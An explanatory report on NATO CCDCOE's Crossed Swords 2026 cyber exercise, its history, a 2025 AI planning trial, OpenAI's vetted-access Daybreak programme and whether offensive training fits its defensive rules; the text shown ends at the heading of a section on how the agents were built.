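# AI agents built with OpenAI's help at the Crossed Swords cyber exercise, November 2026

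## What happened, and who took part?

Crossed Swords is a yearly military exercise in which participants train offensive and defensive cyber operations alongside other military action. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training body in Tallinn, Estonia, organises it. The 2026 edition ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. In a new training component, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents. Daybreak is the programme through which the American company OpenAI gives vetted security teams access to its cybersecurity models. Few details are public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) covers OpenAI's part in three sentences, which report that the company supported the exercise, that participants built the agents with Daybreak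 and worked alongside them, and that the training stressed human oversight.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model with a goal, some tools and permission to take several steps in a row without a person prompting each one. Suppose the monitoring software on a hospital's network raises 400 security alerts overnight. With a chatbot, an analyst would paste in one alert, read the reply and paste in the next. An agent that can read the alert queue and the maintenance calendar can open each alert, find out which computer set it off, check whether a scheduled update explains it and note the result. In the morning the analyst gets a short list of the alerts that still need a person. Spider's Web's *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026), a Polish report on the exercise, distinguishes agents from chatbots in much the same way, by their ability to use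 tools, work through successive stages of an analysis and return to their operator with results.

An offensive cyber operation is action in or through an opponent's computer systems to gain access or cause an effect, such as shutting down a service. A defensive cyber operation is action to detect, stop or recover from an intrusion into one's own systems. In an exercise, the red team attacks and the blue team defends.

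The security company mnemonic, which took part in Crossed Swords in 2025, described it as mainly offensive, with some defensive work and some activity in the information space. The company described Locked Shields, the CCDCOE's much larger exercise, as mainly defensive. Locked Shields needs skilled attackers, or red teams, for its defenders to face. Cowan (2019), in *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise*, reported that the centre held Crossed Swords ahead of Locked Shields to train the people who would make up those teams.

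Such training usually takes place on a cyber range, an isolated set of computers and networks where attacks do not harm real systems. Tallinn has a well-known one called Cyber Range 14 (CR14). Connell (2026) described American soldiers and members of the Maryland Army National Guard spending five days there in May 2026, practising the defence of critical infrastructure. Crossed Swords also took place in Tallinn, but this does not establish that it ran on CR14.

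### How the news came out

OpenAI's involvement became public on the second day of the exercise, two weeks before the company wrote about it. On the morning of 3 November, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that the CCDCOE had launched the exercise and was bringing AI agents and Daybreak into offensive cyber operations training. Later that day, the newsletter *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) gave the dates and headcount and presented the exercise as a test of how AI changes cyber operations and the human decisions needed to control them.

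OpenAI published its own account, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, on 17 November. It begins with the access that NATO's own institutions have to the company's models, and Crossed Swords is one of several items it covers. The trade press published summaries within hours. By the evening the news agencies NTB and AFP had released a story, which the Norwegian site ABC Nyheter ran as *Nato samarbeider med OpenAI om datasikkerhet* (2026). The Defense One report by Tucker (2026), *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, is timestamped 00:39 UTC on 18 November, which was the evening of the 17th in Washington. Later on the 18th, member states and cyber industry leaders met at NATO headquarters for the alliance's annual Cyber Defence Conference (NATO, 2026). It may be a coincidence that OpenAI published its post the day before.

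The emphasis shifted towards defence between the two dates. Kovacs wrote about offensive training. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI used the term "cyber operations", which covers both attack and defence, under a title about defence. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, spoke of giving defenders better tools to find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) before attackers get to them. These accounts don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the coverage of 17 November could easily miss that Crossed Swords is mainly an offensive exercise.

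The dates and headcount come from the organiser, the CCDCOE, whose release is quoted at length in Investment Watch Blog's *NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called “Crossed Swords”* (2026), an otherwise unreliable post. The centre reported more than 250 participants from "over 40 NATO and non-NATO member states". It said the exercise trains military command staff who manage offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, as well as the specialists who do the technical work, and that it had linked the exercise to one for special operations forces. Its director, Tõnis Saar, spoke of growing demand for training in multi-domain operations, which combine cyber action with action on land, at sea or in the air, but his quoted statement does not mention AI.

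Most of what is public about the agents comes from OpenAI, including the details about the exercise's new component, the use of Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate the agents, the people working alongside them, and the emphasis on oversight. OpenAI was describing the use of its own product, so its account is poor evidence of how well Daybreak served participants, though it is decent evidence that they used it. Kovacs had also reported Daybreak's presence two weeks earlier, most likely from the CCDCOE's announcement of the exercise.

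Press reports add a few details without naming their sources. According to Spider's Web, the exercise environment held locally running models as well as Daybreak. *Учения у границ России* (Сучу, 2026), a Russian translation of an article from the American magazine The National Interest, also says that participants used a "local environment" together with Daybreak. The two reports may well go back to the same statement, so they should not count as independent confirmation. If they are right, some of the agents may have run on models that OpenAI did not supply. Сучу lists the participants as cyber operators, threat hunters (people who search a network for intruders that automatic tools have missed), digital forensics specialists and special operations units. The presence of special operations units fits the CCDCOE's remark about the joint exercise with special forces.

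Spider's Web reports that the 2026 exercise had the first separate training track on AI agents, and Сучу reports that Daybreak appeared there for the first time. AI had already been part of the exercise. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a presentation by the director and deputy director of the previous year's edition, had "AI Integration & Experimentation" in its subtitle.

### NATO, the CCDCOE and the NCIA

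Most headlines about the exercise paired OpenAI with "NATO", using the name to cover three different bodies. NATO is an alliance of 32 states with a headquarters and a military command structure. NATO has accredited the CCDCOE, but the centre is outside that command structure. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs and protects NATO's own networks.

Locked Shields shows how separate these bodies are in practice, because the CCDCOE organised the 2026 edition and NATO took part as a participant. The exercise had nearly 4,000 participants. NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) reports that a team of NATO cyber experts took part with Norway and Iceland from 21 to 23 April, working from the Norwegian Cyber Command in Lillehammer.

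OpenAI works with the NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to cybersecurity models for protecting real networks, and it supported the CCDCOE's training exercise, Crossed Swords. Zorz (2026) distinguished the two organisations in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, which opens with the NCIA and names the CCDCOE as the organiser of Crossed Swords. Tucker mentioned them together, with NATO's access to the models in the headline and the exercise in the summary line beneath it.

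OpenAI wrote that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The company gave that figure for its work with the NCIA, so it doesn't show how many tokens the agents in Tallinn used over five days.

Tucker's summary line also has "NATO operators" building and deploying the agents. "NATO" is too narrow because the alliance has 32 members and more than 40 countries took part, so at least nine were outside it even if every member sent someone. The CCDCOE confirms this by referring to NATO and non-NATO states. "Operators" may also be too narrow. In 2025, as mnemonic reported, private companies were for the first time an integral part of the exercise's response planning, and the CCDCOE has described command staff as one of the main groups it trains. "Participants", the word OpenAI and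 the CCDCOE both used, is safer.

EconoTimes, Zorz, Spider's Web and Сучу all describe the agent component, but none gives the number of people who worked with agents or names their countries. It could have been most of the 250 participants or a few dozen, so the total headcount can't be taken as the number of people who built agents.

### A second exercise in Tallinn, and a rumour

Cyber Coalition 2026, another large cyber exercise, began in the same city on 27 November, three weeks after Crossed Swords ended, and the two are easy to confuse. *NATO Exercises 2026* (Großwald, 2026), a calendar last updated on 18 November, places Cyber Coalition at CR14 and gives its end date as 3 December. *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (Николаев, 2026), a Russian state media report that relays NATO's press service, gives 4 December. The calendar does not list Crossed Swords. This is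 weak evidence of the exercise's separate status, because Großwald compiles the list from NATO's military headquarters, an American military media service and national defence ministries, and could miss an event that the CCDCOE announces.

Cyber Coalition is NATO's own exercise and focuses on defence. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025 strengthens Alliance readiness* reports that Allied Command Transformation, one of NATO's two strategic commands, led seven scenarios in the 2025 edition, including attacks on critical infrastructure and malicious activity inside backup systems. The teams are supposed to cooperate, and The Watch described storylines that no nation can win without sharing what it knows with the others.

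In 2026 the planners made the setting more realistic by having participants practise responding to attacks on digital systems in their own countries, rather than defend invented ones as before. InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes an unnamed adversary trying to knock out energy supply and disrupt aviation and railways across Eastern Europe and the Balkans. The adversary's methods followed those of the Russian intelligence services, and Ukrainian specialists took part so that the other participants could draw on their experience. The summary mentions OpenAI only as one of several companies with which NATO is widening its cooperation, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET, and does not mention participants building agents.

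Published headcounts for Cyber Coalition differ by about 500. Николаев cites NATO's press service for a count of around 1,300 cyber defence specialists from 29 member states, plus representatives of partner countries. InternetUA cites the Financial Times for a figure of more than 1,800 military and civilian specialists. The larger number may include the partners and supporting staff whom the smaller one leaves out, but neither account gives a breakdown that would confirm this. On either count, the exercise was at least five times the size of Crossed Swords.

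Investment Watch Blog linked Crossed Swords to a series of technology outages that it said began with a major Microsoft outage on 12 November, six days after the exercise ended. The blog based this link on the timing, which does not show that the exercise caused any of the outages.

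## What does Crossed Swords train, and how had it used AI before?

Crossed Swords grew out of training for the red team of Locked Shields, CCDCOE's large defensive exercise. In 2023, more than 3,000 Locked Shields participants from 38 nations spent four days protecting real computer systems from attacks in real time, while also reporting incidents, making strategic decisions and solving forensic, legal and media problems, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defense exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2023). The 2026 edition had more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The first edition, 16 years earlier, had only four nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

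The attackers in Locked Shields are there to help train the defenders. *Crossed Swords*, a 2019 paper from the organisers' side by Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi, pointed out that most cyber exercises used red teams this way. Exercises meant to train the attackers themselves were rare, narrow or secret, and the three knew of no earlier research paper on how to design one.

### From a workshop to an exercise for 240 people

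The CCDCOE held its first red-team workshop in 2014 and has run the exercise since 2016, according to the National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory (2023), which took part in the 2023 edition. Biermann (2019), writing for the US Air Force, calls the 2019 edition the third, while CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords Reached New Levels of Multinational and Interdisciplinary Cooperation* (2020) calls the next one the sixth. CERT.LV is Latvia's computer incident response team and organised both editions jointly with the CCDCOE. The counts probably differ because some people include the early workshops and others don't.

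The training was purely technical at first. In 2017, the organisers combined a cyber operation with physical force ("kinetic" force, in military terms) for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *European Cyber Center Conducts Exercise With First Cyber-Kinetic Engagement* (2017).

The 2019 edition ran from 28 January to 1 February and was the largest Crossed Swords up to that point, with more than 100 participants from 21 countries. Cowan reported two new features, unmanned ground vehicles (robots that drive without a crew) and a cyber command element. The command element changed the training more, because a technical team with a commander can no longer spend a week breaking into whatever looks interesting. It has to produce particular effects at particular times, and someone has to explain to the commander what is feasible.

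The 2020 edition in Riga brought together more than 120 technical experts, members of cyber commands, special forces operators and military police, working in several locations at once. The 2025 edition had 240 participants from around 40 nations, according to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025). *Maryland Guard Participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian Partners* (Hoover, 2026) gives the number of countries as about 45 and the dates as 27 October to 7 November. The CCDCOE opened the exercise on 4 November, so Hoover's dates may include days of preparation. The planners also ran a technical test at the end of September, according to the CCDCOE.

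The range of countries is wide partly because of how the centre is funded and staffed. Every NATO member sponsors it, and by the end of 2023 eight partner countries also contributed, according to Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023).

The CCDCOE has changed how it describes the exercise. In December 2024 it announced an "offensive cyber operations exercise" that would cover the entire cyber kill chain, the sequence of steps from an attacker's first look at a target to the intended effect. A year later it used the headline "cyber operations exercise", and Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 edition, quoted a description of it as a "comprehensive cyber defence exercise". The exercise took on more defensive work in 2025, but the wording seems to have changed more than the content. mnemonic still found it mainly offensive, and the centre's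 director, Tõnis Saar, called at the opening for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities". OpenAI later wrote about the 2026 edition under a title about defence, language the organisers had already adopted.

### Who does what

Blumbergs and colleagues describe the 2019 chain of command in some detail, partly because no country had made its own public. A cyber commander directed the operation and coordinated the effects the teams were to achieve. The small group under the commander consisted of the red team leader, an intelligence officer and an operational security officer, whose job was to keep the opponent from learning about the operation. Five sub-teams of specialists did the hands-on work. Three worked on different kinds of computer system and their users, one examined captured devices and data, and one carried out physical operations. After several editions,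 the organisers had decided that sub-teams worked best with six to ten people, because larger groups were hard to manage and smaller ones lacked some of the skills.

This reversed the arrangement in Locked Shields. About fifty attackers trained against a blue team of at most four people, all with red-team experience. The blue team played both the opponent and the opponent's ordinary computer users, and judged whether each attempt to gain a foothold was good enough to succeed.

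Another group, the yellow team, monitored the networks and showed the attackers almost immediately what a defender could see of their activity. Blumbergs and colleagues report interviews and a survey from the 2017 edition on whether this helped. Most trainees preferred to follow the results on four large screens in the room, which they checked about every 45 minutes, and most agreed that they had learned more about how others could detect them. These are the trainees' opinions. The organisers had not yet studied how much participants learned or remembered, and listed this as future work.

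The exercise was also hard by design. There were more technical tasks than the red team had time for, so it had to choose which ones mattered for the mission. Up to 2019, only one red team had achieved all its objectives, and the others had achieved some.

The 2025 edition had two cyber headquarters in place of the single commander of 2019. The Estonian Cyber Command led one, and NATO's Cyber Operations Centre and Cyber Security Centre led the other, each on behalf of a fictional nation. A headquarters of this kind decides what it wants to achieve, draws up a plan and gives tasks to the units under it. Dall and Hladky list the other roles:

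- Offensive cyber units carry out operations against the opponent's systems. Some of the units in 2025 were under a headquarters' command and others played "volunteers", the exercise's version of an "IT army" of civilians who join a conflict from their own computers.
- Threat hunters work in their own side's networks, where forensics and incident response specialists establish what an intruder did and how to recover.
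- Legal advisers assess whether the law permits a planned operation.
- Information operations staff deal with what the opponent and the public see and believe.
- Special operations forces carry out physical missions in small, highly trained groups.
- Public bodies and private companies bring knowledge of critical infrastructure. Those that run it worked together in a new task force, and mnemonic helped the planners to understand operations within privately owned systems.

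The lawyers can stop an operation. In 2019 legal advisers worked at every level of the chain of command, and the red team could complete its mission only if its response was lawful. The advisers used the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal scholars to how international law applies to cyber operations. In one typical problem, an opponent sent an attack through a neutral country, and the red team was unsure what it could do to systems there. In 2025 the organisers added a trial of a digital emblem from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which marks protected computer systems as a red cross marks a hospital.

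### How a cyber action supports a physical one

A mission from the 2017 exercise shows why special forces and computer specialists train together. According to Federal Times, participants had to regain control of a military system, which included retrieving electronic equipment and data storage devices.

A laptop that soldiers take from a building is of little use to them until somebody reads what is on it. In the design that Blumbergs and colleagues describe, the forensics sub-team does this, receiving devices from the field and data from the network specialists. If it finds a message on the laptop giving the location of a second device, the soldiers have their next objective, which they could not have found by searching the building. If the laptop instead contains information about the opponent's network, the network specialists can use it.

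Both groups also have to agree on timing. If the soldiers move before the forensics team has finished, they may go to the wrong place, but if they wait too long, the opponent may notice that the laptop is missing. The commander has to decide when they move, which is one reason a command element and physical missions fit well together in training.

### The story, and what is public about 2026

A fictional conflict gives the participants a reason to act. In 2019 it took place among the Cyberbian islands, each a sovereign country. The participants work for Berylia, a small NATO member with a modest military. Crimsonia is large, well armed and increasingly aggressive, and Revalia is neutral. Over successive editions, Crimsonia escalated from cyberattacks on Berylia's critical infrastructure to planting insiders, blockading the island and finally invading it.

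Although the exercise is mainly offensive, it can still count as defence because, in the story, the participants are responding to an attack. Blumbergs and colleagues call this approach responsive cyber defence. The organisers made Crimsonia's actions severe enough to amount to an armed attack, which gives a state the right to defend itself under international law. If the provocation were milder, much of what the red team practises could be unlawful.

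Dall and Hladky describe the 2025 scenario only in general terms, as motivated by real geopolitical developments and with room for possible future ones. For 2026, the CCDCOE described the training audience of command staff and technical specialists in nearly the same words as the year before, and Kovacs described joint training in cyber and kinetic operations. It is unclear which fictional countries were in conflict that year, or whether the two headquarters and the infrastructure task force returned.

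The headcount rose slightly, from 240 in 2025 to more than 250 in 2026. Special operations forces had taken part in 2025, and in 2026 the centre also linked Crossed Swords to a separate exercise for them. The biggest change was the new component on AI agents. The organisers had tried using AI in 2025, but in a much more modest way.

### The 2025 trial

In 2025 the organisers wanted to find out whether a language model could help military staff plan. Dall and Hladky describe the objective as "initial experimentation". Their overview also mentions AI support for tactical operations, but the set-up they describe is for planning. Participants planned first without AI, then with it.

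The organisers ran openly available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power. They took the models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and used two free programs. Ollama runs a language model on one's own machine, and Open WebUI provides a chat page for it in a browser. Anyone with a decent computer could build a similar setup in an afternoon. The exercise and its documents were unclassified, so the security rules for a real plan did not apply.

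The organisers gave the system three kinds of material:

- The first was the exercise's own documents. These were the scenario, the starting conditions and the "country books", which describe the fictional nations.
- The second was NATO's guidance on planning and on cyberspace operations. It included the first four phases of the alliance's operational planning directive, which take a staff from its first awareness of a crisis to a finished plan.
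- The third was a set of templates for describing a country. One of them, PMESII, has a heading each for political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information matters.

A planner normally fills in such a template by reading the country books and sorting their contents under the right headings. This takes a long time and requires more patience than brilliance, so it is a sensible task to try with a language model.

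### How the model answered from documents

No language model could have learned the details of that year's fictional countries in training, so the organisers supplied them using retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The directors don't give their settings, but the usual procedure has four steps. Suppose a planner wants to know which civilian networks the force depends on to move troops from the port to the border.

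1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into short passages. A country book might yield one passage on the port, another on the railways and another on the power supply.
2. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. When the planner types the question, the program turns it into numbers in the same way and picks out the few passages whose numbers are closest. Here these might be the passages on the port's cargo system and on railway signalling, and a paragraph of doctrine on civilian infrastructure.
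4. The software puts these passages together with the question and passes the whole text to the language model. The model writes an answer from it, for example that troop movements depend on the cargo system and the signalling network.

This suits a small server because a model has to process every word it receives, and five relevant passages take much less computing than several hundred pages of documents. The planner can also ask a follow-up question straight away, and the organisers can update the material by adding a document, without retraining the model.

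The third step is the weak point. The country book's chapter on energy might mention that a single substation powers all the railway signals, which matters a great deal to anyone moving troops by rail. But the passage is about electricity and may not look much like a question about troop movements, so the program could leave it out. The model would then write a fluent answer that omits the substation, and the planner would have no way to tell from the text that something was missing. A model can also misread a passage it receives, or add a claim that none of the passages supports.

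### What the directors concluded

Dall and Hladky reported that the system could produce in seconds results that would have taken several hours to compile. They saw a chance to automate parts of the work and so speed up the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People would still make the decisions, with AI supporting them.

They also found that the system needed expert users. Users had to know the subject well enough to frame a useful request, be familiar with the documents and NATO's procedures, and be able to check the answer for errors and gaps. A planner who has read the country book may remember the substation, for example, while a newcomer would probably accept the system's answer. The system was therefore likely to be most useful to people who could have done the work without it, because they could tell when it was wrong.

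Dall and Hladky's slides give no completion times, error counts or ratings of the finished plans that would allow a comparison between planning with AI and planning without it. The change from hours to seconds is therefore best read as their impression from watching the trial. It is believable, since a language model writes faster than a person reads, but it applies only to compiling the material. The planners still had to check the results, which would reduce the time saved.

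The order of the trial would also have made any measurement hard to interpret. If the same people planned the same operation twice, they already knew the scenario the second time and would have been faster even without AI. To separate the two effects, the organisers could have had half the planners start with AI and half without it, or given the teams two scenarios of similar difficulty. That would have been a lot to ask of a first attempt during a busy exercise, and the directors did not present the trial as a controlled experiment. But the trial can't show how much planning time AI saved or whether the plans were any better.

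### From answering questions to taking action

In a 2025 list of expectations for the future, the directors wrote that expert knowledge was gradually moving to AI agents, and that "national" agents defending the interests of different countries might one day compete. They ended by asking where else in the exercise AI could be useful. If press reports of locally running models are right, the 2026 component may have kept part of the earlier approach.

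According to the directors, the 2025 system answered planning questions, and a person decided what to do with each answer. If the model left out the substation, the mistake stayed in a draft until a planner caught it or built it into the plan. An agent acts on its own answers, so an early mistake can lead to several wrong steps before anyone reads its output.

Dall and Hladky expected that asking the right questions and critically analysing the answers would become more important as AI spread. Both skills still apply to agents, but the analysis becomes harder. An expert can take time to check a planning assistant's finished answer, but people have to do some of the checking on an agent while it is working, or before it starts, when they decide what it may do without approval.

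## What did OpenAI provide?

OpenAI gave participants in the 2026 exercise access to Daybreak, which it opens only to approved people and organisations. In 2025 the organisers of Crossed Swords had downloaded their language models from a public website. Access to Daybreak is the only contribution that several accounts of the exercise confirm. It is unclear whether OpenAI also sent staff to Tallinn or trained the participants.

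### What Daybreak is

OpenAI built Daybreak on an earlier scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which let vetted users apply some of its models to security work. CyberScoop reported that the scheme had grown to thousands of individuals and organisations by May 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 Cyber, a model adapted to security tasks, for users who passed identity checks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the Daybreak programme on 11 May 2026 in a post that longform.social reproduced. Turner (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, gave the date as 12 May and said the programme aimed to help developers build more secure software from the start. On 22 June, OpenAI updated its Codex Security plug-in, released the full version of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model and started a partnership programme to speed up repairs, according to Le Monde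 Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). On 10 August, it added two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

Daybreak combines models with tools for using them. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, connects a model to a team's code and tests. Codex Security adds tools to investigate a suspected vulnerability, check that it is real, repair it and report the result. For example, a team that maintains a hospital's booking site could use Codex Security to review the site's code. If it found a likely flaw, it could prepare a repair for a developer to accept or reject.

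OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the programme's main page, reports that work on 41 open-source projects produced 858 possible issues and 263 patches. The projects' maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches. Finding flaws was evidently faster than fixing them, although some of the remaining issues may have been duplicates, false alarms or still waiting for review.

OpenAI launched two more tools on 12 November, six days after Crossed Swords ended, so participants could not have used them in the exercise unless they had early access. Daybreak Defense Factory prepares patches, and Daybreak Red Team uses several agents to test web applications. Le Monde Informatique pointed out that Daybreak Red Team is easy to confuse with Daybreak Red, an access level that already existed in August.

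### Why OpenAI restricts the models

Suppose the hospital's booking site has a flaw that lets one patient open another's record. A developer who wants to fix it and a thief who wants the records both have to find the faulty code and confirm that the flaw is real. They could send a language model the same request, and nothing in the text would show who wrote it.

Ticong (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* that security teams face an awkward problem, because legitimate defensive work can look like the activity that a model is trained to restrict. If the model refuses a developer's request, the developer loses a useful tool, but a model that answers it will also answer a thief who sends the same request. Vetting gives OpenAI information that a request doesn't contain, such as who is asking, which organisation they work for and what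 they have permission to test.

The public models are therefore much more restrictive. SiliconANGLE reported that their filters block most cybersecurity prompts and that Daybreak removes many of those filters. "Most" may be too strong, since OpenAI's help page says its standard models can be used for secure code review, patching and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system). The difference is largest for advanced work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reported an internal OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent. Such a wide gap probably comes mostly from refusals, and it gives little idea of how often either model would succeed against a defended network.

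An approved user may still misuse the models, or someone may steal their account, so OpenAI also restricts how the models can be used after approval.

### Who gets access

Adults, companies and governments can apply. According to OpenAI's help page, applicants may have to describe their organisation and security skills, the defensive work they plan and the account they expect to use. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

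Individuals face unusually strict rules to prevent account theft. An applicant needs a paid plan, must pass an identity check and must register at least one physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. The required security setting also turns off sign-in by password or text-message code, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's page. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations follow a separate procedure.

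After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects before a model responds any differently. In the Codex app, the user then has to turn it on before making a request, or the model will refuse as often as it would for anyone else. The table gives the levels of access as OpenAI described them in late November 2026.

| Level | Who can have it | Models and refusals | Typical work |
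|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with standard refusals, and no specialised cyber models | Reviewing code, patching, threat modelling |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but usually standard refusals on the newest ones | Sorting reported vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

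Even with Daybreak Red, some requests are refused. OpenAI's usage policies apply at every level, and customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or share it with outsiders.

As an exception, OpenAI lets security companies in its partner programme use the models in work for their own customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps the access and agrees the limits of each job with the customer. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include identity checks, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

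### What reached the exercise

There is little evidence that OpenAI supplied anything beyond access to Daybreak. Tucker wrote that operators built the agents "with help from OpenAI", and EconoTimes reported that the company had supported the exercise. Either description could mean that OpenAI provided user accounts or that it sent a team of engineers. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a billion-dollar programme that includes training and technical support as well as subsidised access. But that programme is for organisations that protect essential services, such as local governments and community banks, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI trained anyone in Tallinn. It is also unclear whether the CCDCOE paid for the access.

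Zorz and Fox and Lion name Daybreak but no model version. Daybreak covers both general and specialised models, so several are possible. GPT-5.6 Cyber is a reasonable guess, since every organisation with Daybreak Red could use it. GPT-6 Cyber is less likely. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set, but OpenAI released it on 5 November, the fourth of the exercise's five days. The organisers would have had to plan the training around an unreleased model or switch to it with a day left. OpenAI could have given them early access, but there is no evidence that it did.

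The level of access is also uncertain. Daybreak Red covers red teaming, so it would have suited the offensive side of the exercise better. If the participants' agents mainly sorted alerts or analysed malware, Daybreak Blue would have been enough.

It is also unclear which organisation held the approval and was therefore responsible for keeping users within the permitted scope. Daybreak's rules limit access to approved internal users of a named organisation, but Crossed Swords brought together soldiers, officials and company staff from more than 40 countries. The CCDCOE might have obtained access and enrolled the participants as its own users for the week. Each participant's employer might have applied separately, though that would have meant a lot of paperwork, or OpenAI might have agreed special terms for the exercise.

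### Does an offensive exercise fit a defensive programme?

OpenAI presents Daybreak as help for defenders, and the help page limits the programme to "authorized defensive cybersecurity work". But Kovacs reported that the CCDCOE was bringing Daybreak into training for offensive cyber operations.

The case for a conflict starts with the different purposes of the two activities. A company that hires people to break into its booking site wants a list of flaws to repair. In Crossed Swords, the offensive units attack an opponent because their commander needs some effect, such as a service that stops working at the right moment. The attackers don't have to repair the opponent's systems afterwards, so a military unit could practise this for years without making any software safer.

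The participants also take home what they learned. Some work for armed forces that may carry out offensive operations against real opponents, and the CCDCOE's director has called for strong offensive capabilities. On this view, OpenAI helped train attackers, even though the practice targets were harmless.

The first argument that they fit is that participants have permission. The opponent in Crossed Swords is a fictional country, so the organisers almost certainly built or borrowed its networks for training. Attacking those networks with the organisers' consent harms nobody outside the exercise and meets the condition that Daybreak customers stay within systems they own or are allowed to test. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which approved users must accept, forbids compromising a system with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. None of these would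 apply to a participant who kept to the exercise network and its rules.

Daybreak has also allowed offensive work for most of its existence. In June 2026, OpenAI listed "authorized offensive testing" as one of three categories of customer work. Its examples included red teaming and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). When Daybreak Red launched in August, The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reported that its members could "go on offense". OpenAI's help page still listed the same category around 21 November, so it very probably applied during the exercise.

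By the end of November, OpenAI had removed the list of categories from the page and now described Daybreak Red as meant for "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research". Customers at that level could still use the specialised models with fewer refusals, so the change seems to be mainly in wording.

Another argument is that practising attacks improves defence. The red teams that train at Crossed Swords give the defenders in Locked Shields stronger opponents, and people who know how an attack looks from the attacker's side are better placed to catch one. OpenAI uses the same method on itself. On 2 November, the day the exercise began, it announced that researchers from the company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defences. This example supports the general argument more than it supports the exercise, because OpenAI can fix whatever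 Cathedral finds, while the benefit of Crossed Swords depends on what participants later do with their skills.

Ukraine is a useful comparison because it has access to Daybreak during a war. Stan (2026), in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, reported in September that OpenAI had opened the programme to Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure, a defensive purpose even by a narrow definition. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. Crossed Swords involved no real conflict, but it is harder to classify as defensive because it trains military staff in attack as well as defence.

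OpenAI does not seem to object to military customers as such. On the Daybreak help page, it invites governments to apply and lists no separate rule for armed forces. Under Daybreak's rules, permission to test a system matters more than whether the tester is in the military. In its post of 17 November, OpenAI described NATO's early use of its tools as supporting the alliance's mission. AI CERTs' *OpenAI’s NATO Move Redefines Military AI Defense Landscape*, a post by a training vendor and so a fairly weak source, reported that OpenAI already supported GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, when it approached NATO about its networks.

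The exercise fits those rules. "Defenders" describes the customers OpenAI wants to be associated with, but the rules permit a broader range of work than the word suggests. The objection about what participants do later is stronger, but it applies to all red-team training, since people who learn to break into a practice network by hand also keep that skill afterwards.

The rules would matter more if someone wanted to use Daybreak in a real operation. Suppose a participant from a national cyber command builds an agent in Tallinn and later wants to run it against a hostile state's network. The participant's government might authorise the operation under its own law, but the network's owner would not. The Cyber Abuse Policy requires "proper authorization", and the wording on the help page does not make clear whether a government's order would count. The same page is stricter about testing, for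 which the customer must own the system or have explicit permission. On a plain reading, this rules out the operation unless OpenAI has agreed different terms with that government. OpenAI's rules would not stop the participant from building a similar agent on another company's model, or on a freely available one running on the unit's own computers.

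## How were the agents built, and what did they do?

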